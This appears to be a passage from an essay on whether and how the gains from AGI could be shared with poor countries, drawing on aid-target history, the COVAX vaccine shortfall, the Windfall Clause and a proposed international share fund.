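Few countries are as generous as Norway. In 1970, the UN General Assembly set a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid. Only five of 31 donor countries exceeded it in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. Donors gave more money as they got richer, but hardly a larger share of their income. Together they gave about 0.34% in 1970 and 0.37% in 2023, although their income per person had more than doubled.

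This partly supports the argument for waiting. If donors kept giving 0.37% of their income and that income grew tenfold, aid would also grow tenfold, to over $2 trillion a year. If all of it reached the people now in extreme poverty, each would get about $3,000 a year, enough to transform their lives. It would not close the gap, because donors would still keep over 99% of a much larger income.

A government can easily undo even a legal commitment to aid. Britain wrote the 0.7% target into law in 2015, cut aid to 0.5% in 2021 after the pandemic damaged its finances, and announced in 2025 that it would cut aid to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence. If the transition to AGI brought military rivalry, aid budgets would probably face similar pressure just when poor countries needed aid most.

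The COVID-19 pandemic tested whether rich countries would share something vital in an emergency. In 2020, governments and international health organisations set up COVAX, a programme to buy vaccines for countries at all income levels. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of that. Rich countries had signed contracts with manufacturers before COVAX did, and some had ordered enough to vaccinate their people several times over. At the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with under a tenth in low-income countries.

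The failure happened because doses were scarce and governments wanted their own citizens to have them first. COVAX had a contract with the Serum Institute of India, its largest early supplier, but India stopped most exports when its own cases surged in the spring of 2021. Supplies later recovered, and COVAX delivered almost 2 billion doses, many of them after the worst of the pandemic. Cost doesn't explain the failure, since IMF economists estimated in 2021 that vaccinating widely enough to end the pandemic everywhere would cost about $50 billion and produce some $9 trillion in economic gains.

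Money should be easier to share than scarce vaccine doses, because a dollar sent to Malawi doesn't leave an American without treatment. Chips and electricity would be more like vaccines if they were in short supply during the transition. A promise to supply either could fail in the same way as a promise of vaccines, with the supplier's host government blocking delivery despite a signed contract.

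### The cost of waiting

A promise to share AGI's proceeds, even if fully kept, would do nothing for people who die before AGI arrives. About 4.8 million children under five died in 2023, more than half of them in sub-Saharan Africa. At that rate, 48 million would die during a ten-year wait for AGI. Bostrom recognised in *Astronomical Waste* that speed matters more to someone who cares only about people already alive, because many will die before the benefits arrive. But speeding up AGI is a risky way to help these people when bed nets and vaccines already exist.

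A donor could reply that money would do more good if invested, since at 30% a year $1 billion would become almost $14 billion in ten years. But if AGI made everyone rich, there would be far fewer people for the money to save. So the more confident a donor is that AGI's wealth will reach the poor, the stronger the reason to help them before AGI arrives. Investing first makes more sense for a donor who expects AGI to create great wealth without spreading it.

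Waiting could also make the initial distribution of ownership permanent. In O'Keefe and colleagues' worst case, a few companies dominate the world market and their shareholders gain lasting political and cultural influence. The Windfall Clause would only partly prevent this, because it shares profits but leaves control of the AI with the company. Any shares the distributor received would carry no votes.

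Poor countries could acquire some ownership of AI companies before AGI. Dennis and colleagues describe a fund through which a group of governments would buy shares in these companies and pay out the dividends internationally. The fund would need no special promise from the companies. But the shares might lose most of their value if companies outside the fund won, and the country that hosts the companies could freeze the shares, as Western governments froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. Governments rarely freeze the assets of countries they are not in conflict with, so shares are probably safer than a pledge of future aid.

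### Committing now and paying later

A commitment is easiest to get while nobody knows who will win. Bostrom and colleagues (quoted by O'Keefe and colleagues) warn that existing agreements might weaken when change is very rapid. That is a reason to doubt any early promise, but new agreements would be even harder to reach then, because some countries would already be far richer and others resentful.

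Even an unreliable commitment can be worth having. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of one day earning the $2 trillion in the example, and would then be 15% likely to pay if it had signed the Clause and 5% likely if it hadn't. The expected gain from signing is 10% of 10% of $209 billion, or about $2 billion for each year of windfall profits. Drafting the contract and campaigning for it might cost a few million dollars. The probabilities are guesses, but the expected gain would exceed the cost unless they were far too high.

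A vague commitment would be worth much less, because disputes over how to divide the money could delay payment for years. If the $209 billion were split equally among the 193 UN members, each would get about $1.1 billion. That would be over $100,000 per person in Tuvalu, which has roughly 10,000 people, and less than $5 per person in Nigeria. If the money were instead split equally among all the world's people, Nigerians would together receive about $6 billion. Whoever distributed the money would also have to choose between paying governments, which might steal or waste it, and paying people directly, which governments might resent as interference.

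Companies and governments could settle these questions with small sums first. If AI companies gave even $100 million a year starting now, a distributor could pay people in several countries, find out who was missing from its records, and correct its mistakes before the large payments began. The companies' home governments would also have to promise not to block the payments, since a contract with a company in California is worth little to Malawi if the US government can stop the transfer.
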